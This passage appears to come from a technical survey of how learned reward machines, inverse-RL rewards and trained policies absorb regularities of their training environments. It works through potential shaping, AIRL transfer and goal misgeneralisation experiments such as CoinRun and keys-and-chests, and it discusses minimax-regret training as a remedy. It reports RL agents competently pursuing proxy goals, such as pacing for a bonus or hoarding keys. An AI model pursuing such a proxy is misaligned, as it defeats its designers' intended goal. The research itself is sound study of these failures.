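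*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of transfer. Its reward machines use first-order logic, so an arrow can refer to "all yellow checkpoints" without naming each one. An agent learned one of these machines in a grid with two yellow checkpoints, where the task was to visit all the yellow checkpoints and then go to a goal cell. The researchers then reused the machine in grids with four and six.

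The agent had a separate policy for each stage of the task. Ardon and colleagues retrained the policy for visiting the checkpoints and kept the one for going to the goal, and the agent learned the larger tasks much faster than one that started from scratch. When they retrained both policies, starting from the old ones, the gain was smaller with four checkpoints and marginal with six. An agent with a single policy for the whole task failed in the new grids. Transfer therefore depended on how the agent had stored what it learned, even when the specification was right.

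The learned machine was correct, but the data from the first grid were not enough to show this. With only two yellow checkpoints, "visit all yellow checkpoints, then the goal" and "visit checkpoints 0 and 1, then the goal" accept exactly the same attainable traces. The learner favors machines with fewer rules, and the first specification needs fewer. If the owner had cared only about those two checkpoints, the same preference would have produced a spurious requirement, and the agent would have made four unnecessary visits in the grid with six. Under the actual task, a machine that named only checkpoints 0 and 1 would have wrongly accepted traces in the larger grids that visited just those two before the goal.

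Ardon and colleagues expect their learner to leave out irrelevant events, such as visits to blue checkpoints, either because it favors machines with fewer rules or because a later episode contradicts a machine that includes them. If blue checkpoints surrounded the goal, every successful episode would include a visit to one, so no episode could contradict such a machine and only the bias toward fewer rules could exclude the visits. Their transfer tests changed the number of yellow checkpoints but did not include a step that the first grid had forced on the agent.

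## Learned reward functions that contain the training dynamics

In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner observes an expert and infers a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. This function assigns a number to each state and action rather than accepting or rejecting a whole trace. It should transfer better than a copy of the expert's policy, because an agent in a new house can use it to choose new actions. But a reward function can include regularities of the training house too. In the carpet example, it would give a bonus for the carpet instead of making it a required step.

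### A bonus that cancels out in training

In the four-cell corridor version of House 1, the cells from left to right are pantry, hall, carpet and stairs. Moving from carpet to stairs earns a true reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. The discount factor γ is 0.95, and the reward for the first move is not discounted.

Now choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, with 0 for the state that ends the episode. Add

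γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. This change is called potential shaping. The agent receives the discounted potential of each cell it enters and pays it back on the next move. Over a whole episode everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy, so shaping never changes which policy is best. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take this result from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who also showed that no other kind of added reward is safe in this way when the dynamics are unknown.

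Give the carpet a potential of 1 and every other cell a potential of 0. The rewards in the corridor become:

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pantry to hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to carpet | 0 | 0.95 |
| Carpet back to hall | 0 | −1 |
| Carpet to stairs | 1 | 0 |

Stepping onto the carpet adds 0.95, and leaving it one move later subtracts 1 × 0.95 after discounting. The shaped reward is zero for reaching the stairs, but the walk from the pantry to the stairs is worth 0.95², or about 0.90, under both rewards.

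The expert's mistakes do not help the learner tell the two rewards apart. The usual model of these mistakes gives the expert the same bonus for randomness as in the work of Shehab and colleagues, so the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in s, which leaves these probabilities unchanged. The two rewards therefore produce the same distribution of demonstrations in this corridor, and collecting more demonstrations does not help.

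Suppose the learner returns the shaped reward as a table with one number for each cell and action. In a second house, the order of the cells is hall, pantry, carpet, stairs. The table still pays 0.95 for moving right from the hall, but this move now leads to the pantry. Moving left from the pantry returns the agent to the hall and costs nothing. The agent never steps on the carpet, so it never pays the bonus back. Pacing between the two rooms is worth

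0.95 + 0.95 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.95⁴ + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95²),

or about 9.7. Walking from the hall to the stairs is worth 0.95 under the learned reward, so the agent paces forever and its true value is 0.

An agent using the automaton A′ would do well in this house because the carpet is on its way to the stairs. The learned reward fails there even though the house still has a carpet.

### How much one expert leaves open

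The table failed because it attached the bonus to an action and not to the carpet itself. When a reward depends only on the state and the action, shaping adds the average over the possible next states:

γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let E map Φ to the table with entry Φ(s) for every pair (s, a), and let P map Φ to the table of averages Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′). The tables that shaping can add form im(E − γP), the image of E − γP, which is a subspace with as many dimensions as there are states. This subspace depends on P, so a table that cancels out in one house generally does not cancel out in another.

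Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that describes every reward compatible with one expert. Choose any value v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then makes the expert's policy π optimal with those values:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

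where λ is the weight of the bonus for randomness. In a house of 25 cells with four actions, the reward has 100 entries and the learner is free to choose 25 numbers. One of these degrees of freedom adds the same constant to every reward, which changes no policy if all episodes have the same length or never end. The other 24 can matter when the dynamics change.

Economists studied the same ambiguity earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who studied models that infer people's preferences from their choices over time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions, and adds that the learner can change the reward freely wherever the expert never goes.

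### Rewards that depend only on the state

Some learners do return a shaped reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell the expert's moves from the policy's. The discriminator gives a move the probability

exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

of coming from the expert, where f is a learned function. The policy then trains on f as its reward, plus a bonus for randomness. When the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart, f equals the expert's advantage function, which measures how much an action falls short of the value of the state. This is the true reward shaped with the expert's own value function as the potential.

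A reward of this kind rewards the agent for copying the expert. In the corridor, if we ignore the bonus for randomness, every move to the right has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage. If we reverse the corridor so that the stairs are at the left end, an agent that walks from the pantry to the stairs receives a total reward of about −0.22, whereas an agent that pushes against the right wall forever receives 0.

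To prevent this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h captures the shaping, and the learner discards it after training. The remaining reward g depends only on the state, so it cannot reward an action for where it led under the training dynamics. If the true reward also depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, g recovers the true reward up to a constant.

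The proof requires the training environment to meet a condition that Fu and colleagues call decomposability. For shaping to depend only on the current cell, all the cells that the agent can reach from it in one move must have the same potential. Two cells are linked if the agent can reach both from some cell in one move, and links can form chains. In a decomposable environment, these chains connect every pair of cells, so the potential must be the same everywhere and such shaping can add only a constant.

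A chessboard on which the agent must move one square at every step does not meet the condition. Every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour, so no chain links the two colours. If white squares have a potential of 1 and black squares a potential of 0, then with a discount factor of 0.95, acting from a black square adds 0.95 to the reward and acting from a white one subtracts 1. These changes cancel out for as long as the agent keeps moving. In a new environment where the agent can stand still, staying on a black square adds a total of 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19. Fu and colleagues point out that letting the agent stay in place during training can satisfy the condition.

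The first test used random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward and produced optimal behaviour under new dynamics. The version whose reward also depended on the action did only slightly better than random behaviour.

In a second test, a simulated point had to get round a wall to reach a goal. The opening in the wall was on the left in training and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with state-only rewards reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the agent to take the old route, which was now blocked.

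The third test moved a reward for running forwards from a healthy four-legged robot, the "ant", to one with two disabled legs. An agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130.3 on average over five runs. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and a policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8. The learned reward therefore transferred, but it led to a much lower score than the true reward.

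Later work had trouble repeating the ant result. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents a rival method, reports running AIRL but failing to match the published performance. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a variant of AIRL that reuses old experience. An agent trained on the variant's reward failed to relearn how to move with the altered legs. It succeeded in the maze with the moved wall, but its performance varied widely.

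Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame such failures on the training algorithms and not on AIRL itself. They replace decomposability with the condition

rank(P̄ − I) = |S| − 1,

where P̄ is the matrix of transition probabilities from state to state, averaged over the expert's actions, and I is the identity matrix. They then treat the unknown matrix as random. As the number of states grows, one singular value of P̄ − I is exactly 0 and the others approach 1, so the condition holds with high probability. Their remedy is to use a stable training algorithm to learn the reward and a more data-efficient one to learn the new policy.

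The random-matrix result does not settle whether AIRL's rewards transfer. With a random matrix of this kind, the agent can jump from any state to any other in one step, whereas from a cell in a house it can reach at most a few neighbours. Zhang and colleagues allow for some obstacles, but in a large maze nearly every entry of the matrix is zero.

The condition is also too weak, because averaging over actions removes the information that identifies the reward. On a connected chessboard where the expert takes each action some of the time, P̄ − I has rank |S| − 1, yet a reward that favours black squares fits the expert perfectly. Rolland and colleagues give a condition that does detect the problem by comparing the transition matrices of different actions. It holds only if the expected next value of every non-constant potential depends on the action. The chessboard fails this condition because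 every action from a black square leads to a white one.

### When the true task is not a sum of rewards

A state-only reward can also fail because the task is not a sum of state rewards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show this in a simpler version of their lava grid, where the robot only has to recharge and avoid lava. They used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward to features of the robot's current state, such as whether it was on lava or on a recharging tile. With a discount factor of 0.69, the resulting agent avoided the lava and recharged.

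They then removed one recharging tile. A safe route to another tile remained, but the learned reward now favoured a route through the lava.

The following distances are invented to show how this can happen. Suppose recharging earns 1, multiplied by 0.69 for each move, and touching lava costs p, discounted in the same way. In training, the robot can reach a tile in three moves without touching lava, so any positive p keeps it safe. After the change, it can reach the remaining tile in three moves, with lava on the second, or in eight safe moves. The lava route is better if

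0.69³ − 0.69²p > 0.69⁸,

which is true for every p below about 0.58. Demonstrations in the first layout give little evidence about whether p is above or below that number, because the expert never had to make a long detour.

As in the example from Littman and colleagues, a penalty that enforced a prohibition in one environment failed to enforce it in another. Potential shaping did not cause this failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that a different discount factor would make the agent avoid the lava, but someone would have to find it by checking the agent's behaviour in the new grid. A specification that forbids lava avoids the problem, although their information-gain score can turn a teacher's habit into a requirement.

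### Two houses and the angle between them

A learner can rule out some shaped rewards by observing the expert pursue the same reward in a second house. In the corridor example, an expert that valued the bonus would pace between the hall and the pantry in the second house. If it walks to the stairs instead, the learner can reject the bonus.

Rolland and colleagues give the general condition. Let P⁰ and P¹ be the dynamics of the two houses. A change to the reward that neither expert's behaviour can reveal must lie in both im(E − γP⁰) and im(E − γP¹). Constant tables always lie in both. They are the only shared tables if and only if

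rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

For two houses of 25 cells, the matrix has 50 columns. A learner that knows both experts' exact action probabilities can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 49. Two experts in the same house can also be enough if they discount the future at different rates.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions. Suppose daylight comes and goes in every training house regardless of what the robot does. A learner could add a reward for darkness without changing the best policy in any of these houses. In a new house where the robot controls the lamps, that reward might lead it to switch them off. Rolland and colleagues also show that full identification is not always necessary, since a reward that fits two experts can give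 an optimal policy in a particular third environment even if it differs from the true reward.

Another weakness of the rank condition is that it is either met or not met, with no degrees in between. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a reward can fit two experts almost perfectly in environments that meet the condition and still fail badly in a third environment.

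The example has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the agent moves to state 0 with probability 0.75, whichever action it takes. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The candidate reward is the negative of the true one, so it is −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0.

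The candidate fits the first expert perfectly, because actions there make no difference, and it almost fits the second. With β = 0.01, the second expert takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, compared with about 50.2% for an expert with the opposite reward. The learner would need roughly 50,000 visits to state 0 before this difference was twice the sampling error. Even so, the rank condition holds for every β above 0.

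In the third environment, an agent in state 1 stays there forever. In state 0, action 0 keeps it where it is and action 1 takes it to state 1. An agent with the candidate reward tries to stay in state 0, and loses about 4.81 compared with the best possible value of 16.2, where both figures include the bonus for randomness. (The printed formula for this environment refers to state 1 where it should refer to state 0. As printed, it would give a loss of only about 1.1.)

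Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the two environments are. In a simplified case, each expert's evidence restricts the true reward to a line. Two lines that cross at a wide angle locate the reward well, even if each is slightly blurred, but blurred lines that are almost parallel overlap over a long stretch. Principal angles extend this idea to subspaces with more dimensions. The first principal angle between two environments is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

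Suppose each expert comes within ε̂ of the best possible value under the learned reward. The loss in any environment with the same states and actions is then at most

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ depend on the bonus for randomness and the size of the rewards. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

The bound is too loose to predict actual losses. For the usual entropy bonus it contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward and τ is the weight of the bonus. With R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of the angle in a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds widened the angle, and the learned rewards then transferred better both to a grid with a south wind and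 to a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction from before.

### Small changes in the dynamics

A learner could store a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state, instead of attaching a reward to an action as in the looping example. Shaping would then cancel out in any house, if the agent kept the same discount factor. But the learner gets no information from the training house about combinations that never occur there. And when an action can lead to several next states, only the probability-weighted average of their rewards affects the expert's behaviour.

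Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three actions slip in the same way. The two rewards below fit their description:

| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
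| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, both rewards give an average of 1 for trying to move right, −1 for trying to move left, and 0 for trying to move up or down. The expert therefore behaves the same way under both. On a grid without slipping, the agent moves right under the first reward and left under the second.

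Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the dynamics, even a small change in a single state, the rewards compatible with an expert's policy include some that are as far apart as possible in the new environment. This holds for any policy the expert follows. They measure how far apart two reward functions are with a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and bounds how much an agent can lose by maximising the wrong one.

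They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, and the carpet bonus illustrates this too. Stepping onto the carpet adds 0.95 to the reward, and stepping off subtracts 1. For an agent that discounts by 0.99 instead of 0.95, crossing the carpet results in a net loss of 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04. If the carpet's potential were 1,000, the loss would be 40, and the agent would give up the stairs to avoid the carpet.

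These results seem to contradict another theorem by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, which guarantees that a reward learned from one expert works approximately in environments with similar dynamics. The results differ because Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume a limit. Suppose an action leads to the hall 99% of the time and to the pantry 1% of the time. Adding x to the reward for reaching the pantry and subtracting x/99 from the reward for reaching the hall leaves the average reward unchanged. If the chance of reaching the pantry rises to 2%, these adjustments change the average by x/99, which is about 0.01 for x = 1 but about 10 for x = 1,000. A learner biased toward small rewards therefore has some protection against small changes in the dynamics, but not against large ones such as a rearranged house.

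### Results from 2026

A learned reward may transfer between two environments in only one direction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward taught in the first grid transfers to the second, but teaching only in the second does not rule out rewards that fail in the first.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that observes an expert under several known dynamics, and bounds the learner's loss in a new environment. The bound has two terms. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The second depends on features of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the training environments can reveal, so more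 demonstrations in those environments do not change it.

Villin and colleagues ran experiments in random environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave each learner 100 demonstrations and measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics. In one set of ten training environments, every pair differed to a similar degree, while in the other set some pairs were much more alike than others.

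| What the learner did | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred a reward from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copied the expert's actions from one environment | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Inferred a reward from all ten in rotation | 0.032 | 0.196 |

With a single training environment, inferring a reward gave worse results than copying the expert's actions. Using ten evenly varied environments reduced the loss to about a sixth with the same number of demonstrations. When the ten environments varied unevenly, rotating through all of them helped much less, but choosing among them more carefully reduced the loss to 0.126.

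Other work tries to make better use of an imperfect reward. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) solve the equations for two environments together, whereas researchers usually estimate a reward in one and then plan with it in the other. Solving them together makes the new policy less sensitive to errors in the reward estimate, and a test in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the theory. According to Villin and colleagues, the guarantee requires the original data to cover the situations the agent will meet in the new environment. The method therefore addresses estimation errors more than missing evidence.

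Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward that fits the data and choosing the behaviour that does best under its least favourable reward. Suppose the true and shaped rewards from the corridor were the only candidates in the house where the agent paced between two rooms. Walking from the hall to the stairs is worth 0.90 under the true reward and 0.95 under the shaped one, while pacing is worth 0 under the true reward and 9.7 under the shaped one. The worst case is 0.90 for walking and 0 for pacing, so the agent walks to the stairs.

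The choice depends on how the designer measures performance. If the designer wanted to minimise the maximum regret (the shortfall from the best policy for each reward), the agent would pace. Pacing falls short by at most 0.90, whereas walking could fall short by 8.8 if the shaped reward were the true one.

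## Goal misgeneralisation in trained policies

People can inspect and edit a learned automaton or reward function, but most reinforcement learning agents contain nothing similar. Training adjusts a policy, usually a neural network that turns observations into actions, and an observer has to infer the policy's goal from its behaviour. Such a policy can earn full reward in training, stay competent in a new environment and use that competence to pursue something its designer never intended. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and it partly overlaps with environmental bias.

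### Coins and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They adapted Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. Their agents saw only the pixels on the screen and trained for 200 million steps, typically on 100,000 levels.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the coin appeared in random places instead, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but usually ignored the coin. The reward was correct, since the agent never earned anything for moving right, but in every training level moving right also led to the coin.

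Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent miss it much less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to collect them anywhere in the level.

The CoinRun agent's actor and critic learned different wrong goals. As in many agents, the actor chose moves and the critic estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, an actor that shared the critic's goal would have stayed beside it, but this one walked through and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. By contrast, an agent that plans with A′ takes both its values and its actions from one automaton.

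Their keys-and-chests experiment is closer to the carpet example. The agent moves through a maze, collects keys and uses up one key on each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

Suppose a training maze has five keys and ten chests. Every key can open a chest, so an agent that collects keys and visits chests along the way earns the maximum reward. In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, half of the keys are useless. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which was displayed in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent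 came across them more often than it earned rewards.

The agent had come to pursue a useful step for its own sake. The parallel with A′ is not exact, because A′ requires one carpet crossing and places no value on carpets after that, while the keys agent behaved more as if its learned reward included a bonus for every key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines how reward learning can confuse means with ends. If a person chooses vegetables over ice cream, an assistant cannot tell from the choice alone whether the person values vegetables for their own sake or as a means to something else. The paper gives a simple example in which rewarding the means leads to highly undesirable outcomes, although it might be expected to simply guide the assistant along the route a person would take.

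### What counts as pursuing the wrong goal

A robot that falls over in a new house has also failed to generalise, but it isn't pursuing a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore require two things: the policy earns low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour looks goal-directed. To test for the latter, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode:

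- p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R), the probability of τ if the policy is an agent pursuing some reward function R
- p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d), the probability of τ if the policy is a "device" that follows some fixed rule d for responding to what it observes.

Each η is a prior probability. The policy counts as goal-directed if p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over its trajectories. In a 20-by-20 grid, constructed paths that went efficiently to the goal's former location were millions of times more probable under the agent explanation. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route had only about a 7% probability of coming from an agent. The comparison needs a prior over goals and soon becomes impractical to compute in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

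Shah and colleagues offer a broader definition that is not limited to reinforcement learning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs in a new setting if:

- the model is capable of achieving the intended goal there
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A model is "capable" of a task if a small amount of tuning would make it perform the task well. A goal is consistent with the model's behaviour if the model performs well at that goal without tuning, even if the model has no internal representation of it.

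An agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order illustrates the difference between a failure of capability and goal misgeneralisation. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it misgeneralised its goal: it followed the partner skilfully and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them.

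Their definition also covers explicit goals. In a worked example, an assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It gives each flight a score, which is a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Both times, the only non-stop flight was at night, and Alice took it:

| List | Non-stop at night (chosen) | One stop at night | One stop by day |
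|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cost 7 | cost 4 | cost 8 |
| 2 | cost 8 | cost 5 | cost 7 |

Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for a night flight. Alternative weights of 1, −5 and 2 predict the same choices. In the first list, for example, the chosen flight scores −10 under the true weights, and the others score −12 and −13. Under the alternative weights, the chosen flight scores 9, and the others score 1 and 3. When flights have the same number of stops, an assistant with the alternative weights favours expensive night flights. In the lists, Alice could avoid a stop only by flying at night, just as the robot in House 1 has to cross the carpet.

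### Is environmental bias a case of goal misgeneralisation?

The argument that this is goal misgeneralisation has four premises: the training signal is correct, two goals earn the same reward in training, the learner adopts the wrong one, and the learner stays competent when the environment changes. If an agent learns A′ in House 1 and then plans with it, all four premises hold in some new houses but not in others.

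In House 1, the training signal is correct because the agent earns 1 for reaching the stairs and nothing for stepping on carpet. The signal is less certain to be correct when a learner sees only demonstrations. If the learner mistakes a teacher's habit of crossing the carpet for a requirement, its scoring rule won't match what the teacher wants, even though the demonstrations are genuine. This error is closer to goal misspecification, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as giving a model an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves "misgeneralisation" for a model that draws incorrect general lessons from its training data, and illustrates it with the coin experiment.

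The same automaton can be involved in both failures. The learner that produced A′ has misgeneralised. If a designer then uses A′ to generate rewards for a second agent, that agent has a misspecified reward, which it may pursue perfectly.

A and A′ earn exactly the same reward in House 1, but goal misgeneralisation does not require such a perfect match. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for collecting apples and penalties when monsters caught it, and could collect shields to protect itself. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. Apples had earned rewards during training and shields had not, so the training data was sufficient to distinguish the goal of collecting apples from the goal of collecting shields.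 Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not make this mistake.

An explicit learner that must fit every episode would drop a goal as soon as an episode contradicted it, whereas a policy can keep a goal that fails only occasionally. Langosco and colleagues observed this in a maze where the cheese was always in a region near the upper right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

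It is easy to check whether a learner has adopted the wrong goal if it produces an automaton. In House 1, Cone Lumping produces a carpet requirement, and a search for the fewest states does not. A policy trained directly on the reward can't be checked within House 1, because it walks over the carpet to the stairs, which is consistent with both goals. Only its behaviour in another house can distinguish between them. Shah and colleagues accept this, since their definition allows several goals to be consistent with the same behaviour in the same setting.

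The premise about competence needs more care, because a specification is not a policy. An agent needs a planner to turn A′ into actions, and any competence belongs to the planner. Therefore, only the planner and the automaton together can misgeneralise. They clearly do in the house with the distant carpet, where the agent takes the best possible route for the wrong task, and equally clearly when the robot enters the kitchen with dirty wheels.

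The argument fails in the house with no carpet. The planner can still do the true task, since it would go straight to the stairs if A′ were replaced with A. But A′ gives the agent nothing to aim for, and if it wanders at random, the test of Langosco and colleagues would probably classify it as a device. Shah and colleagues ask that their examples involve a non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible, and there may be no such task here. The agent's behaviour is still a harmful consequence of environmental bias, but it is not goal misgeneralisation.

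Planning agents that generate their own target states can have similar trouble. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most such agents pursued these targets even when they were impossible to reach, and often acted erratically as a result. Adding a component that learned to reject impossible targets improved performance.

The difference between aimless and purposeful failure matters for safety. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a learned reward model. A better model of the environment usually improves generalisation, but if the reward model is biased, it makes the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. An agent using A′ with a poor map might stumble on the stairs and never find the distant carpet, while one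 with a good map makes the whole detour every time.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward over the training environments, so it may not remove a wrong goal that lowers that average only slightly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and propose training against the worst case instead.

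Their model has a collection of levels, such as different houses, a true goal and a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true value by more than C. This shortfall is the policy's regret:

regret(π, house) = best true value in the house − true value of π in the house.

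Suppose A is the true goal, A′ is the proxy, and the state records whether the agent has touched carpet. House 1 is non-distinguishing. In the house with the distant carpet, the best policy for A′ achieves a value of 0.44 under A, where the maximum is 0.81, so its regret is about 0.37. In the house without carpet, an agent that never moves is optimal for A′ and has a regret of 0.81. An agent that happens to walk to the stairs is also optimal for A′ but has zero regret, which is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels only "possibly" distinguishing.

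Suppose that 1% of the training houses have a distant carpet and the rest are like House 1. A policy that always pursues A′ loses 0.37 in 1% of houses, or 0.0037 on average. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy. If it stops within ε = 0.01 of the best average value, it may stop at the policy that always pursues A′. If 90% of the houses where the policy is then used have a distant carpet, its average loss rises to about 0.34.

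Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the share after deployment, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α ≤ ε, some policy is good enough for training, optimal for the proxy, and more than βC below the best true value in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy meets the training objective's standard, but not that training will find it.

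The alternative is to minimise the maximum expected regret. An adversary chooses the mixture of levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains to minimise that regret. Against the policy that pursues A′, the adversary would choose only houses with a distant carpet, raising the regret from 0.0037 to 0.37.

Theorem 2 bounds the trained policy's regret at deployment. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in all of them and has a maximum regret of 0. Any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen, including the deployment mixture. The theorem needs an adjustment if the policy sees only part of the level.

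The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. If House 1 is the only house available, the adversary cannot find a level where a policy that pursues A′ has regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this limit and also assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels that distinguish the goals. In the carpet example, someone must therefore supply a house with a bare route and reward the robot correctly when it takes that route.

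They tested both objectives in three kinds of maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Domain randomisation, the standard method, draws training levels from a fixed mixture.

| Maze | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
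| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agent did well on the usual levels but pursued the proxy in the others. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not enough in every environment.

The researchers compared domain randomisation with two methods that imitate the adversary. One, a form of prioritised level replay, stores the levels where it estimates the agent's regret to be highest and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. In most cases, both methods trained on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels occurred in the original mixture. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every version of the two methods avoided the error when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the original mixture.

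Neither method reached the theoretical ideal in every case. Calculating regret requires the best possible return in a level, which a learner normally doesn't know. The practical version substitutes the highest return the agent has achieved there. In a maze with ten keys and only three chests, an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by luck, so the method underestimates its regret and tends to skip the levels that matter. ACCEL with this estimate did worse in keys and chests than domain randomisation. When the researchers supplied the true maximum, ACCEL was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tested.

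When the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the result depended on whether edits could create them. In the main experiments, edits never turned a usual level into a distinguishing one. In a variant where they could, ACCEL could prevent the error. The equivalent for House 1 would be a simulator that can remove the carpet.

### Which goal a policy picks up

Theorem 1 does not determine which acceptable policy training finds. That depends on the network, the learning algorithm and what the agent has learned before. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measured some of these influences in 8-by-8 mazes.

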